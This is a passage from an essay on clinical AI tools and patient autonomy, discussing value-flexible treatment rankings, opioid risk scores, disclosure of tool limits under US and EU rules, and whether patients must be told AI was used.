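In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that the system threatened patient autonomy because it ranked treatments by how long they would extend life. Some patients care more about avoiding pain or staying independent, and the ranking took no account of that. She also feared that doctors and patients would not notice the value judgement and would assume that the computer had worked out the right answer. She thought it was not enough for the doctor to ask about the patient's wishes afterwards, because the patient would then be reacting to a list that somebody else's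 priorities had already shaped. She called for "value-flexible" tools that rank treatments by each patient's priorities.

One of Di Nucci's three replies to McDougall in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* is that Watson uses machine learning and is not true AI, but this has little bearing on whose values drive its ranking. Another is that machine learning is well suited to taking account of individual preferences, probably more so than an overworked oncologist. This may be true, but it comes close to agreeing with McDougall, who wanted tools that do exactly that.

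Di Nucci's most important reply is that Watson supplies evidence-based advice, while the doctor and patient still decide. He adds that doctors have always pressured patients by how they present options, so the problem predates software. He also worries that including the patient's values in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. Di Nucci is right that a surgeon may favour surgery, but a patient can ask the surgeon why or see a colleague who thinks differently. A widely used ranking, however, repeats the same value judgement in every hospital that relies on it.

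There is some evidence that Watson's rankings were open to dispute. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 studies of Watson in five countries. The system's recommendations matched those of the hospitals' own cancer specialists in 23% to 96% of cases. Agreement was generally lower for older patients and for advanced disease, where more patients probably put comfort ahead of survival. It was also lower where hospitals could not get the recommended drugs, so differences in values can't explain all of the disagreement.

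#### A choice between longer life and speech

Suppose a patient has cancer of the larynx, or voice box. Surgery to remove the larynx would give her eight more years of life on average, while radiotherapy would give her six and a half but preserve her natural speech. (The figures are invented.) A tool that ranks by survival puts surgery first for every patient.

Let a year with natural speech count as 1, and let *q* be what a year without it is worth to the patient. Surgery is then worth 8*q* and radiotherapy 6.5, so surgery is the better choice only if *q* is above 6.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.81. Surgery is better for a patient who puts *q* at 0.9 (7.2 against 6.5), but radiotherapy is better for a teacher who puts *q* at 0.7 (6.5 against 5.6). Ranking the treatments by survival amounts to setting *q* at 1 for both patients. More accurate survival figures wouldn't help the teacher, since the example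 already assumes that the figures are right.

How much this matters depends on what the screen shows. If it lists both treatments with separate columns for survival and speech, the doctor can ask the patient which matters more to her, and the tool has given advice in Di Nucci's sense. If it labels surgery "recommended", McDougall's worry applies, because doctor and patient may both mistake a value judgement for a medical finding. If it shows only the top option, the patient may never learn that she could have kept her voice.

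A patient could enter *q* into a value-flexible tool, which would rank the treatments accordingly. Showing the survival and speech figures beside the ranking would partly address Di Nucci's worry about opacity. A harder problem is that few people know what life without speech would be worth to them until they have lived it, so the number should be a starting point for the conversation with the doctor, not a replacement for it.

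*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) uses the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy to separate two effects Watson may have on autonomy. The way Watson presents its results may affect decisional autonomy, roughly the ability to reach a decision that fits one's beliefs and values. In the larynx case, the label "recommended" could distort how the teacher weighs her options. The way Watson produces knowledge may affect practical autonomy, the ability to act on that decision. For example, a tool built only on survival data might never offer the treatment she wants.

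They also propose measuring the damage by value-congruence, the extent to which patients end up with treatments that match their values. The measure comes from research on leaflets and videos that help patients choose a treatment. A hospital could ask patients about their priorities before they see a doctor, then compare how well their treatments match those priorities with and without the tool. The measure doesn't show whether doctors consulted their patients, since a doctor who guessed their wishes correctly without asking would still score well.

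### Dependence on expertise and domination

A patient under anaesthetic depends completely on the anaesthetist, but the anaesthetist cannot act as she pleases. She needs a licence, she has to keep a record of what she does, and the patient can sue her if she is careless. Philip Pettit and other political philosophers say that a person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their life without having to answer for it. On their view, a kind master still dominates his slaves, because he can stop being kind whenever he likes.

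Suppose a hospital raises the threshold for its sepsis alerts because nurses are struggling with the number of them. The hospital may well be right to do this, even though more septic patients will go unflagged. But if it doesn't have to tell anyone or explain why, its patients are subject to unchecked power even when it chooses well. If a committee that includes nurses and patients can demand an explanation and reverse the change, patients still depend on the hospital's expertise but are much less exposed to domination.

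Independent testing is a check of this kind, which strengthens the reliability objection. A developer that must prove its tool's accuracy for each stated use cannot do as it likes, even if nobody can explain the model. Transparency without such a check does less to limit power. A hospital could publish the formula for a simple points score and still dominate its patients by refusing to hear any challenge to the score.

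Holm, who with Thomas Ploug has defended a patient's right to refuse AI, similarly observes that a patient sometimes needs an adequate response to a challenge rather than an explanation. To make a challenge, the patient might need to know what data about her the system used, how well it performs, what alternatives there were, and who is responsible for the decision.

### When a score outweighs the patient's word

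Opioid risk scores show how a tool can weaken a patient's position in conversations with a clinician. Most American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, combines these records with other health data to give clinicians a score for the patient's risk of overdose. *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* reports that providers in more than 45 states have it in their electronic records, although there is no evidence that it is safe or reduces overdose deaths.

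A patient with chronic back pain might tell a new doctor that she takes her tablets exactly as prescribed. The doctor could still cut her dose after seeing a high risk score from an AI tool. The doctor would then be giving the score more weight than the patient's own account, which is normally the main evidence about her pain. She cannot contest the score because she doesn't know what raised it.

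*Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* (Khan and Ewuoso, 2024) sets out two concepts from the philosopher Miranda Fricker that help to describe the wrong. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice about who someone is leads others to give their word too little credit. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot express or make sense of an important experience because their group has been largely excluded from shaping society's shared concepts.

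Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, argues that the scores cause hermeneutical injustice, although the back-pain patient's complaint sounds like testimonial injustice. On her account, the system comes to determine what terms such as "misuse" mean, without human oversight, and this damages understanding between doctor and patient. If "high risk" in the clinic just means a high score, a patient who needs large doses for real pain has trouble describing her situation in terms the doctor will accept.

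A doctor can sometimes doubt a patient's word without wronging the patient, for example when a blood test shows a drug the patient denies taking. Whether she can reasonably trust a risk score over the patient's word therefore depends largely on how accurate the score is. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the scoring models from technical specifications and ran them on prescription and insurance data. Precision (positive predictive value) ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, against a reported benchmark of 0.75, so even the best rebuilt model was wrong about roughly two out of three patients it flagged. NarxCare itself may do better than these reconstructions, but outsiders can't easily check because the system is proprietary.

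If the real figure is near 0.32, a doctor who treats every flagged patient as a misuser will be wrong more often than right. A flag would then justify asking the patient some questions but not cutting her dose. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* argues that reliance on such tools encourages the belief that opioid companies are trustworthy and patients are not.

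### When the clinician and the patient disagree about an output

So far the clinician and the patient have mostly shared an interest in resisting a tool, but they can also disagree. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. An imaginary but well-tested AI tool recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Evidence on such small clots is mixed, and guidelines allow either choice. The patient has had a bad experience with blood thinners and fears bleeding, so in this version the patient and doctor agree.

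Suppose instead that the patient's brother died of a clot, and she has seen the recommendation and wants to follow it. The doctor still wants to override it. Professional autonomy protects the doctor's judgement, and informed consent gives patients a right to refuse treatment but not a general right to demand it. But patient autonomy favours letting the patient decide which risk she would rather run.

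The doctor's reason for disagreeing should matter a great deal here. She may have information the tool lacks, for example that the patient bled again last week, and overriding the output is then a proper use of her expertise. But if she accepts the tool's estimates and is simply more afraid of bleeding than the patient is, she is putting her own values in place of the patient's. Clinicians hold professional autonomy for the patient's benefit, so it gives her little support for doing this if the treatment is one that competent doctors would offer. In either case she owes the patient an explanation. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that she might also settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the tool had first proposed.

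### How a tool can enlarge autonomy

Without the tool, the patient in that altered case would have heard one opinion and probably accepted it. She learned from the output that another reasonable treatment existed, which gave her grounds to ask why her doctor had ruled it out. A tool could help the teacher with cancer of the larynx in the same way, if her surgeon had mentioned only surgery and the screen also listed radiotherapy. Durán and Jongsma recommend this sort of design, in which the patient gets a ranked list of suitable treatments with their risks and side effects instead of a single answer.

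Clinicians can benefit too. A junior doctor who suspects that a senior colleague has missed something may find it easier to speak up if a tool's output supports the concern. Pozzi and colleagues argue that disagreement with a tool is useful because it can prompt a doctor to reconsider the diagnosis, repeat a test or adjust a dose.

A tool is a poor check on a clinician who defers to it, and automation bias makes deference likely. Agreement between the doctor and the tool can also mislead. Pozzi and colleagues cite work by Rosenbacke and others on "false confirmation", in which both make the same mistake and the doctor becomes more confident. The tool works best as a check when the doctor forms a view before looking at its output.

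### A test for a tool in use

The same software can enlarge autonomy in one hospital and erode it in another, so the test has to be applied to a tool as people actually use it. Four questions cover most of the ground:

1. Does the patient hear about at least as many reasonable options as she would without the tool?
2. If her values were different, could the plan be different?
3. If she or her clinician gives a reason to doubt the output, will someone with the power to change the plan consider it in time?
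4. Can people outside the group that chose the tool's target and threshold make that group explain its choices and, if necessary, change them?

If every answer is yes, clinicians and patients are relying on expertise in the ordinary way. A yes to the first question may also mean that the patient has more choice than before. A no to either of the first two questions suggests that someone else's values are deciding her care, while a no to either of the other two suggests domination.

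A ranking of cancer treatments that shows only the option with the longest survival fails the first two questions. An opioid score fails the third if the doctor won't listen to the patient's explanation. A sepsis alert rarely has trouble with the first two, since almost everyone wants sepsis caught early. A dying patient who has declined further antibiotics is an exception. The third question is harder for a sepsis alert because, although a nurse can dismiss a false alert, a missed case gives staff no output to question, and the patient's protection depends on staff who keep looking for sepsis anyway. The answer to the fourth varies from hospital to hospital.

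A tool should be compared with the care patients would actually get without it. An oncologist with ten minutes per patient may mention only one treatment, and software that lists two would then be an improvement, even if it ranks them crudely.

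## What clinicians need to know about a tool's limits

A nurse or doctor who wants to challenge an output needs a reason to doubt it, and that reason often has to come from people who have seen the tool fail on other patients. Disclosure to clinicians, whether half a page or a long technical document, is adequate if it lets them judge when not to rely on an output.

Telling a clinician about a tool's limits is different from explaining how the tool works inside. Few nurses could describe the optics of a pulse oximeter, the clip that measures blood oxygen through a fingertip, but they need to know that the reading can look normal in carbon monoxide poisoning, that cold fingers make it unreliable, and that the device tends to overestimate oxygen in patients with dark skin. An explanation of an AI tool's output can leave out this kind of information. If a screen attributes a sepsis alert to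 a fast pulse and a high white cell count, the nurse still doesn't know how often such alerts are wrong. The explanation may help her in other ways, such as by letting her notice that one of the listed values is a typing error. But she can't spot every error from one patient's chart, and she can't tell from it whether the tool misses half the sepsis cases among people on chemotherapy.

### The contents of a useful notice

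A notice that meets the standard would cover at least these points:

- The intended use, meaning what the tool predicts, how far ahead, and what staff should do with the output.
- Excluded patients, for whom the developer did not design or test the tool.
- The training population, including which hospitals and years the records came from.
- Performance by subgroup and site, because an average can hide a group for whom the tool does badly. Patients over 69 were such a group in the Boston test of Epic's sepsis model.
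- The threshold in use, and who chose it.
- Error rates at that threshold, both the share of alerts that are wrong and the share of cases the tool misses. The AUC can't replace them, since it doesn't describe any particular threshold.
- The dates of the last update and of the last test on local patients.
- Known failures, such as situations in which the tool gives no score or a misleading one.

Here is how a notice might look for an invented tool at an invented hospital:

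| Tidewater Sepsis Score 3.1 | Notice to ward staff |
|---|---|
| Use | Prompts a nurse to check an adult inpatient for sepsis developing in the next six hours. Do not use a low score to rule sepsis out. |
| Not for | Under-18s, pregnant patients, intensive care. |
| Trained on | 210,000 adult stays at three city hospitals, 2019 to 2023. Few of these patients were on dialysis. |
| Alert threshold | 30 out of 100, chosen by our sepsis committee. |
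| Per 1,000 stays here | 40 patients develop sepsis. The tool flags 26 and misses 14. It also flags 104 patients without sepsis, so one alert in five is right. |
| Where it does worse | Over-75s: one alert in eight is right. Chemotherapy patients: it misses half the cases. East campus: one alert in seven is right. |
| Known failures | No reliable score until the first blood count is back. No repeat alert for eight hours after you dismiss one. |
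| Dates | Last updated March 2026. Last tested here September 2026. |
| Questions about an alert or the threshold | Sepsis committee, extension 4410. |

Most lines in the notice could change what a nurse does, though none describes the algorithm. The figures for missed cases are as useful as those for false alarms. Of the 870 patients without an alert, 14 will develop sepsis, or about one in 62, so she has to keep looking for it herself.

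The developer can supply the intended use, the exclusions and the training population. Only the hospital knows its threshold, and it has to measure the local error rates or have someone else measure them. The measurements should use scores from before staff suspected sepsis, since Kamran and colleagues showed how much a model's apparent accuracy can depend on scores from afterwards.

### The American rule on source attributes

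In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others proposed "model cards", short records of what a machine-learning model is for and how well it works for different groups. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) developed a one-page version for clinicians, the Model Facts label. The first label described Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model, according to DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. Federal officials later cited the label several times in the HTI-1 rule.

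The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies health record software, finalised the HTI-1 rule in late 2023. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the rule contained the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

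From January 2025, developers whose certified software offered a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises these as covering the tool's developer and funding, its purpose and intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

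Both duties are about to end. In December 2025 ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, Healthcare Dive (2025) reported. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version removes only 14 and revises another seven. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), it removes the requirements to display source attributes, keep them up to date and manage risk, which included monitoring for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practice change). ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026 and it takes effect on 28 December, as GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* records, so in early December 2026 the 31 attributes are still a legal requirement.

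According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The department's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, so it doesn't show what the cards cost. A large majority of commenters on the removal opposed it.

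HTI-5 still allows developers to publish the cards. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and again with each update. This should work for a large hospital group with lawyers and data scientists. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to have staff who can test the tool, so it loses the most from the change.

### FDA guidance on independent review

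The FDA addresses this indirectly, through the definition of a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded some decision support software from that definition. One condition, described in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient. The FDA regulates software that fails this condition as a device.

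The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version from earlier that month. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends meeting the condition by having the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The software should also give the clinician relevant facts about the patient and point out other "knowns" and "unknowns", according to an analysis in the National Law Review. A missing blood count would presumably be an unknown.

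These recommendations concern a tool's limits more than its inner workings. This makes sense, because a clinician can check whether her patient resembles those in the validation study, but nobody can review the calculations of a very complex model.

The FDA's guidance gives developers an incentive to document their tools, since a well-documented tool may escape device regulation, but it isn't binding and does not require them to tell clinicians anything. The incentive is also weak for urgent tools. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, software intended for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review. The agency has not said which decisions are time-critical, but those prompted by a sepsis alert seem likely to count, since the alert is meant to make staff act sooner. If they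 do, better documentation might not keep the alert out of device regulation. Covington also notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI, so developers of AI tools have to work from criteria written for decision support in general.

Many of the tools built into electronic records fall outside the FDA's device review. Nonalgorithmic points out that the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal minimum standard for these tools once HTI-5 takes effect. A tool could comply with that rule even if six out of seven of its alerts were wrong.

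### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

European law comes closer to a direct duty to disclose limits. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers (its word for developers) of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system must come with instructions for use that state its intended purpose, the level of accuracy the provider found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger health. The instructions must also cover planned changes, maintenance and the measures that let humans oversee the system. Where appropriate, they must include the system's performance for particular groups of people and information about the training data.

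This covers most of the sample notice, but it goes to the hospital. According to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*, the hospital must then follow the instructions for using the system, monitor it, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They argue that clinicians can't oversee or override a system without understanding its limitations, so in practice the hospital has to train them. But a hospital could easily file the instructions away and run a general course on AI, which would teach the nurse that algorithms can be biased but not that this one performs badly on the east campus.

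None of this binds developers of AI medical devices yet. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed both dates. The law firm CMS reports that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Before the change, Dennstädt and colleagues urged hospitals to be ready by August 2026. They cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act's obligations. Many hospitals will therefore probably welcome the delay.

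The duty could change again before it starts. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the medical device rules to make them the primary framework for AI devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). For now, clinicians in Europe depend on the existing Medical Device Regulation, which requires instructions for use but has no provisions written specifically for AI.

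### Whether clinicians find and use the documentation

A clinician can act on a tool's documentation only if it contains the facts she needs. In a study published in 2022, before HTI-1, Jonathan Lu and other researchers at Stanford compared the documentation for 12 widely used Epic models with 15 published reporting guidelines, which together contained 220 items. The median model's documentation included 39% of them. Some of the items are of little use on a ward, so 39% isn't as bad as it sounds. The pattern of omissions is still a concern, because the documentation consistently covered the intended use and the AUC but was much weaker on external validation and results for subgroups, which a clinician would need to tell whether the tool suits her patient.

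HTI-1 was meant to fill such gaps, and ONC concluded that it had not helped. In its proposal, quoted by Healthcare Dive, ONC said there was "no publicly available evidence" that the transparency requirements had improved care, for example by leading hospitals to remove deficient algorithms or test a tool on local data. This lack of evidence supports ONC's conclusion less than it seems to, because the requirements had been in force for less than a year and a hospital that rejects a tool after reading its card has little reason to announce it.

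ONC's point that clinicians rarely opened the cards is more convincing. A hospital with 20 predictive tools would have 620 entries for its staff to read (20 × 31), and a nurse with a deteriorating patient won't search a menu for them. But low use at the bedside is weak evidence about the cards' value to others. According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters on HTI-5 argued that the real readers are the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. A committee that reads the card once, before buying the tool, can protect every patient on whom the hospital would have used it.

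Neither the Stanford comparison nor ONC's observation tests whether a short notice improves clinicians' decisions. A hospital group could find out by introducing a notice on randomly chosen wards and counting how many false alerts and how many true alerts staff dismiss. Counting the dismissed true alerts is essential because a notice that makes nurses distrust every alert would also reduce unnecessary tests.

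### Responsibility without power

One objection is that even a notice that clinicians read may work against them, because it moves responsibility to the people with the least control over the tool. A nurse who has been told that a tool misses half the cases among chemotherapy patients may get the blame when it misses one, since the developer and the hospital can both say they warned her. But she can't retrain the tool, lower its threshold or find more time to check those patients.

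The usual reply is that clinicians can't make a reasoned decision to override an output without knowing how often it is wrong. In the Boston test of Epic's model, 20 of every 140 alerts were right, so the odds that a flagged patient had sepsis were 1 to 6. Suppose a nurse sees that a flagged patient has just come back from physiotherapy and that the patient's pulse is already settling. If this is three times as common in flagged patients without sepsis as in those with it, the odds fall to 1 to 18, or about 5%, which isn't far above the 3.3% for all patients in that study. The nurse could reasonably dismiss the alert and check on the patient again later.

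Now suppose another tool's alerts are right 60% of the time. The odds start at 3 to 2, and the same observation lowers them to 1 to 2, a 33% chance that the alert is right. Dismissing that alert would be reckless. The nurse saw the same thing in both cases, and she can judge how much weight to give it only if she knows the tool's error rate. A confidence signal for each output might also help, but she would still need to know how often such signals are right.

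Knowing a tool's error rates can also help clinicians protect patients when the tool's owners have a financial interest in its answers. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, is running a pilot called WISeR in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The vendors' pay comes partly from savings on denials. Not every reversal means that the AI was wrong, since a cautious system might be designed to leave doubtful requests to humans. Still, a reviewer who knows the reversal rate and how the vendors are paid has good reason to read each unapproved request closely. The public knows how often reviewers reversed the AI only because the Electronic Frontier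 Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

The reply shows that clinicians need the information, but not that giving it to them is enough. The nurse can use an error rate to dismiss one alert, but not to fix a threshold that produces six false alarms for each true one or to get a missing subgroup into the training data. The hospital and the developer are responsible for addressing those limits, and warning staff shouldn't count as addressing them. A hospital could meet the disclosure duty proposed in California's AB 2575 and still leave the limits unchanged.

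A hospital can avoid much of the problem by giving people the documentation they can act on. The committee that buys the tool gets the full card and must decide whether the tool is good enough for each group of patients. If the tool misses half the cases among people on chemotherapy, the committee can switch it off for them or pay for extra nursing checks. Ward staff get the short notice, time to respond to the alerts, and the name of someone who can change the threshold.

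## Whether patients must be told that AI was used

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether a patient has given informed consent if he wasn't told that his doctor relied on AI. In the example, a doctor advises a man with prostate cancer to have his prostate removed. She gives him the usual information about the operation, including its chance of eliminating the tumour and the risks of impotence and incontinence. She doesn't tell him that she based her advice on software that analysed his age, tumour size and other records and recommended surgery over monitoring.

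### Two legal tests

American courts use one of two tests to decide what a doctor must disclose. In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), the Kansas Supreme Court required the disclosures that a reasonable practitioner would make in similar circumstances. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a doctor had not warned a young man that back surgery could cause paralysis. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant in deciding whether to have the treatment.

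According to Cohen, the states divide roughly evenly between the two tests. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, which would exclude most risk scores under either test.

The test based on doctors' customs gives patients little claim to be told about AI. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and her colleagues as saying that doctors don't usually discuss decision aids such as automatic electrocardiogram readers with patients. The test is also partly circular for a new technology. As long as few doctors mention AI, the law doesn't require any of them to, so few have a legal reason to start.

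The materiality test is more open, but Cohen concludes that doctors will usually meet it too without mentioning AI. Doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and no court expects them to list these. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that there is little case law and that current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

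Cohen thinks a patient would have a stronger claim in four situations:

- The patient asks whether the doctor used AI, and the doctor misleads him.
- The software largely makes the decision, for example because doctors adopt its recommendations automatically.
- The hospital uses the tool for some purpose other than the patient's health, such as saving money.
- The doctor has no good reason to believe that the tool's recommendations are right.

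The third has some support in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), in which a doctor removed a patient's spleen without saying that he planned to develop a cell line from it. California's Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose research or financial interests that may affect their judgement. A tool that a hospital bought to steer patients towards cheaper treatment might raise the same concern.

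The fourth is more doubtful. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) argues that a patient's consent cannot justify the use of a faulty tool. Telling the patient about a tool doesn't give a doctor grounds for trusting it, and a doctor who has no such grounds should stop using it.

This is convincing for a tool that does worse than a doctor working alone, but some cases are less clear. Cohen imagines software that recommends breast cancer treatment from mammograms and was trained on too few Black women. It may be less accurate for them but still better than the alternative, or nobody may know how it compares. Switching it off to protect them could then harm them. Telling them about the uncertainty lets them decide whether to seek another opinion. *Race in the Machine* (Bridges, 2024) goes further and argues that obstetricians, and health care providers generally,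 should disclose their reliance on AI that probably encodes racial inequities.

### Whether AI resembles a substitute surgeon

Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, makes a broader case for disclosure. It concentrates on radiology, where software sorts the queue of scans, flags suspected abnormalities and influences the radiologist's first impression. The argument runs roughly like this:

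1. Doctors must disclose facts that a reasonable patient would consider significant in deciding about care.
2. Courts already treat the identity and role of the decision-maker as such a fact when another surgeon steps in, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading.
3. AI can take part in a diagnosis or treatment decision in a comparable way.
4. When it does, the doctor must therefore tell the patient.

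Rodriguez proposes that the duty to tell patients should begin when AI goes from being a background tool to being a "meaningful participant" in the judgement. The doctor would have to acknowledge the AI's role but not explain its calculations. The rule would not give patients a veto over AI or a human-only pathway.

#### What the surgery cases establish

The second premise has good support in court cases about surgery. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man had asked for a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones, but two of the urologist's partners operated instead. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a patient has the right to know who will operate, and that if a supervised trainee will operate, the consent form should show this. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Oklahoma Supreme Court required a surgeon to get consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation.

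The comparison is weaker for diagnosis. Perna had chosen his surgeon by name, whereas few patients know who will read their scan. The Oklahoma court stressed that the substitution exposed the patient to a higher risk of injury, but a good AI tool should lower the risk. Cohen also points out that most courts do not require surgeons to disclose their inexperience, although many patients would want to know. He still finds the comparison plausible in some diagnostic cases. If a patient books an appointment with a famous diagnostician and a junior colleague secretly makes the diagnosis, the patient seems to have a complaint even if the junior is competent.

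#### Textbooks and calculators

Doctors don't tell patients which textbook they consulted or that they used a calculator, so it is fair to ask why they should disclose their use of AI. One answer is that an AI tool makes a judgement about a particular patient, while a textbook gives general information that the doctor must apply. But automatic electrocardiogram readers also judge individual patients, and doctors rarely mention them. Either doctors should mention them, or judging an individual patient isn't enough to make a tool a participant whose use must be disclosed.

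A better distinction is whether the doctor also makes the judgement. Neonatologists use an online calculator that estimates a premature baby's chance of survival from three facts, including the baby's sex and whether the mother received steroids. The doctor can see every input and knows what else matters. Rodriguez describes a contrasting case, in which a doctor tells a patient that her MRI scan shows no tumour, and she learns weeks later that an algorithm made that determination. She had believed that a person judged her scan, and she might have asked for a second reading if she had known.

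The strength of Rodriguez's argument depends on how a radiology department uses the software. If a radiologist reads every scan before seeing the software's marks, the software is a second check, much like a textbook, and the argument is weak. The argument is strong if the software reads first and the radiologist looks closely only at the scans it flags, because a patient with an unflagged scan may get no real human reading. Software that only reorders the queue falls in between, because every patient still gets a human reading but some wait longer.

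A disclosure rule would be hard to apply if it depended on how much a doctor had relied on the software, since automation bias can affect doctors without their noticing. Hospitals could instead tell patients about software whenever a doctor sees its output before forming her own view, or when the output determines which cases she examines closely. This would be easier to check, though it would cover some tools that doctors routinely ignore.

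Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects the argument from materiality and three others, and concludes that clinicians have no general duty to disclose. The comparison with surgeons supports a duty only where the patient reasonably but wrongly believes that a person made a judgement.

#### What a patient would have to prove

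Even if a court accepted Rodriguez's argument, it might award the patient nothing. To win an ordinary informed consent claim, a patient must show that an undisclosed risk came about, and that he or a prudent person in his position would have decided differently if the doctor had mentioned it. Suppose the man with prostate cancer becomes incontinent because of surgery, a risk his doctor had warned him about. He would have to identify another risk that came from the software, and persuade a jury that he would have refused the operation had he known about it. Cohen expects these requirements to defeat most claims, though he notes that even a remote threat of lawsuits has led the profession to write guidelines.

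Surgical patients can sometimes avoid the problem by suing for battery, or unauthorised touching, which doesn't require the same proof. They probably can't do this when software is only used for advice, because the surgeon who operates is the one the patient agreed to.

### What patients say they want

Whether reasonable patients would consider AI significant is partly a question of fact, and polls offer some evidence. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. In it, 72% called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. Pew also asked which uses providers should disclose:

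| Use of AI | Should tell me |
|---|---|
| Analysing scans | 81% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% |
| Explaining laboratory results | 80% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% |
| Scheduling appointments | 56% |

Over half of respondents (53%) also said they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with what they had. Nearly half (46%) didn't know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. Of the 16% who said one had, 22% felt they understood its use extremely or very well, which is about 3.5% of all adults.

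People may want to be asked for permission as well as informed. *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare*, a Verasight poll of 1,000 adults in November 2025, found that 54% wanted to give permission each time their health system used AI for clinical purposes such as diagnosis. Another 32% wanted only to be notified, and 14% wanted neither.

These answers don't settle whether AI use is material in the legal sense, which depends on whether a fact would matter to a reasonable patient's decision about treatment. People can want to know something that wouldn't affect their decision. For example, more than half of adults want to know if AI books their appointments, but this can hardly affect whether anyone accepts an operation. Some of the demand for disclosure is probably a general wish for openness, which hospitals have reason to respect even if the law doesn't require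 them to.

It is also easy to agree in a survey that a doctor should tell you something. Respondents didn't have to give up five minutes of an appointment to hear about the software, and they had little idea how many tools a hospital stay might involve. Cohen suggests an experiment closer to the legal question, in which researchers would give people the same treatment recommendation, mention AI to only half of them, and compare how many in each group accept it.

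Even then, courts would have to decide which reactions are reasonable, and opinions may change as AI becomes more familiar. Disclosure rules would affect how familiar it becomes, because people learn about AI in medicine partly by hearing that their own doctors use it. The desire for disclosure also varies between groups. White adults in the Pew survey were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to hear about AI in scans, diagnoses and laboratory results.

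The polls are better evidence about trust. If four in five adults think a provider should tell them about AI in diagnosis, a hospital that says nothing risks a bad reaction when its patients find out. But telling patients would not by itself satisfy the 63% who want more say.

### Consent, notice or neither

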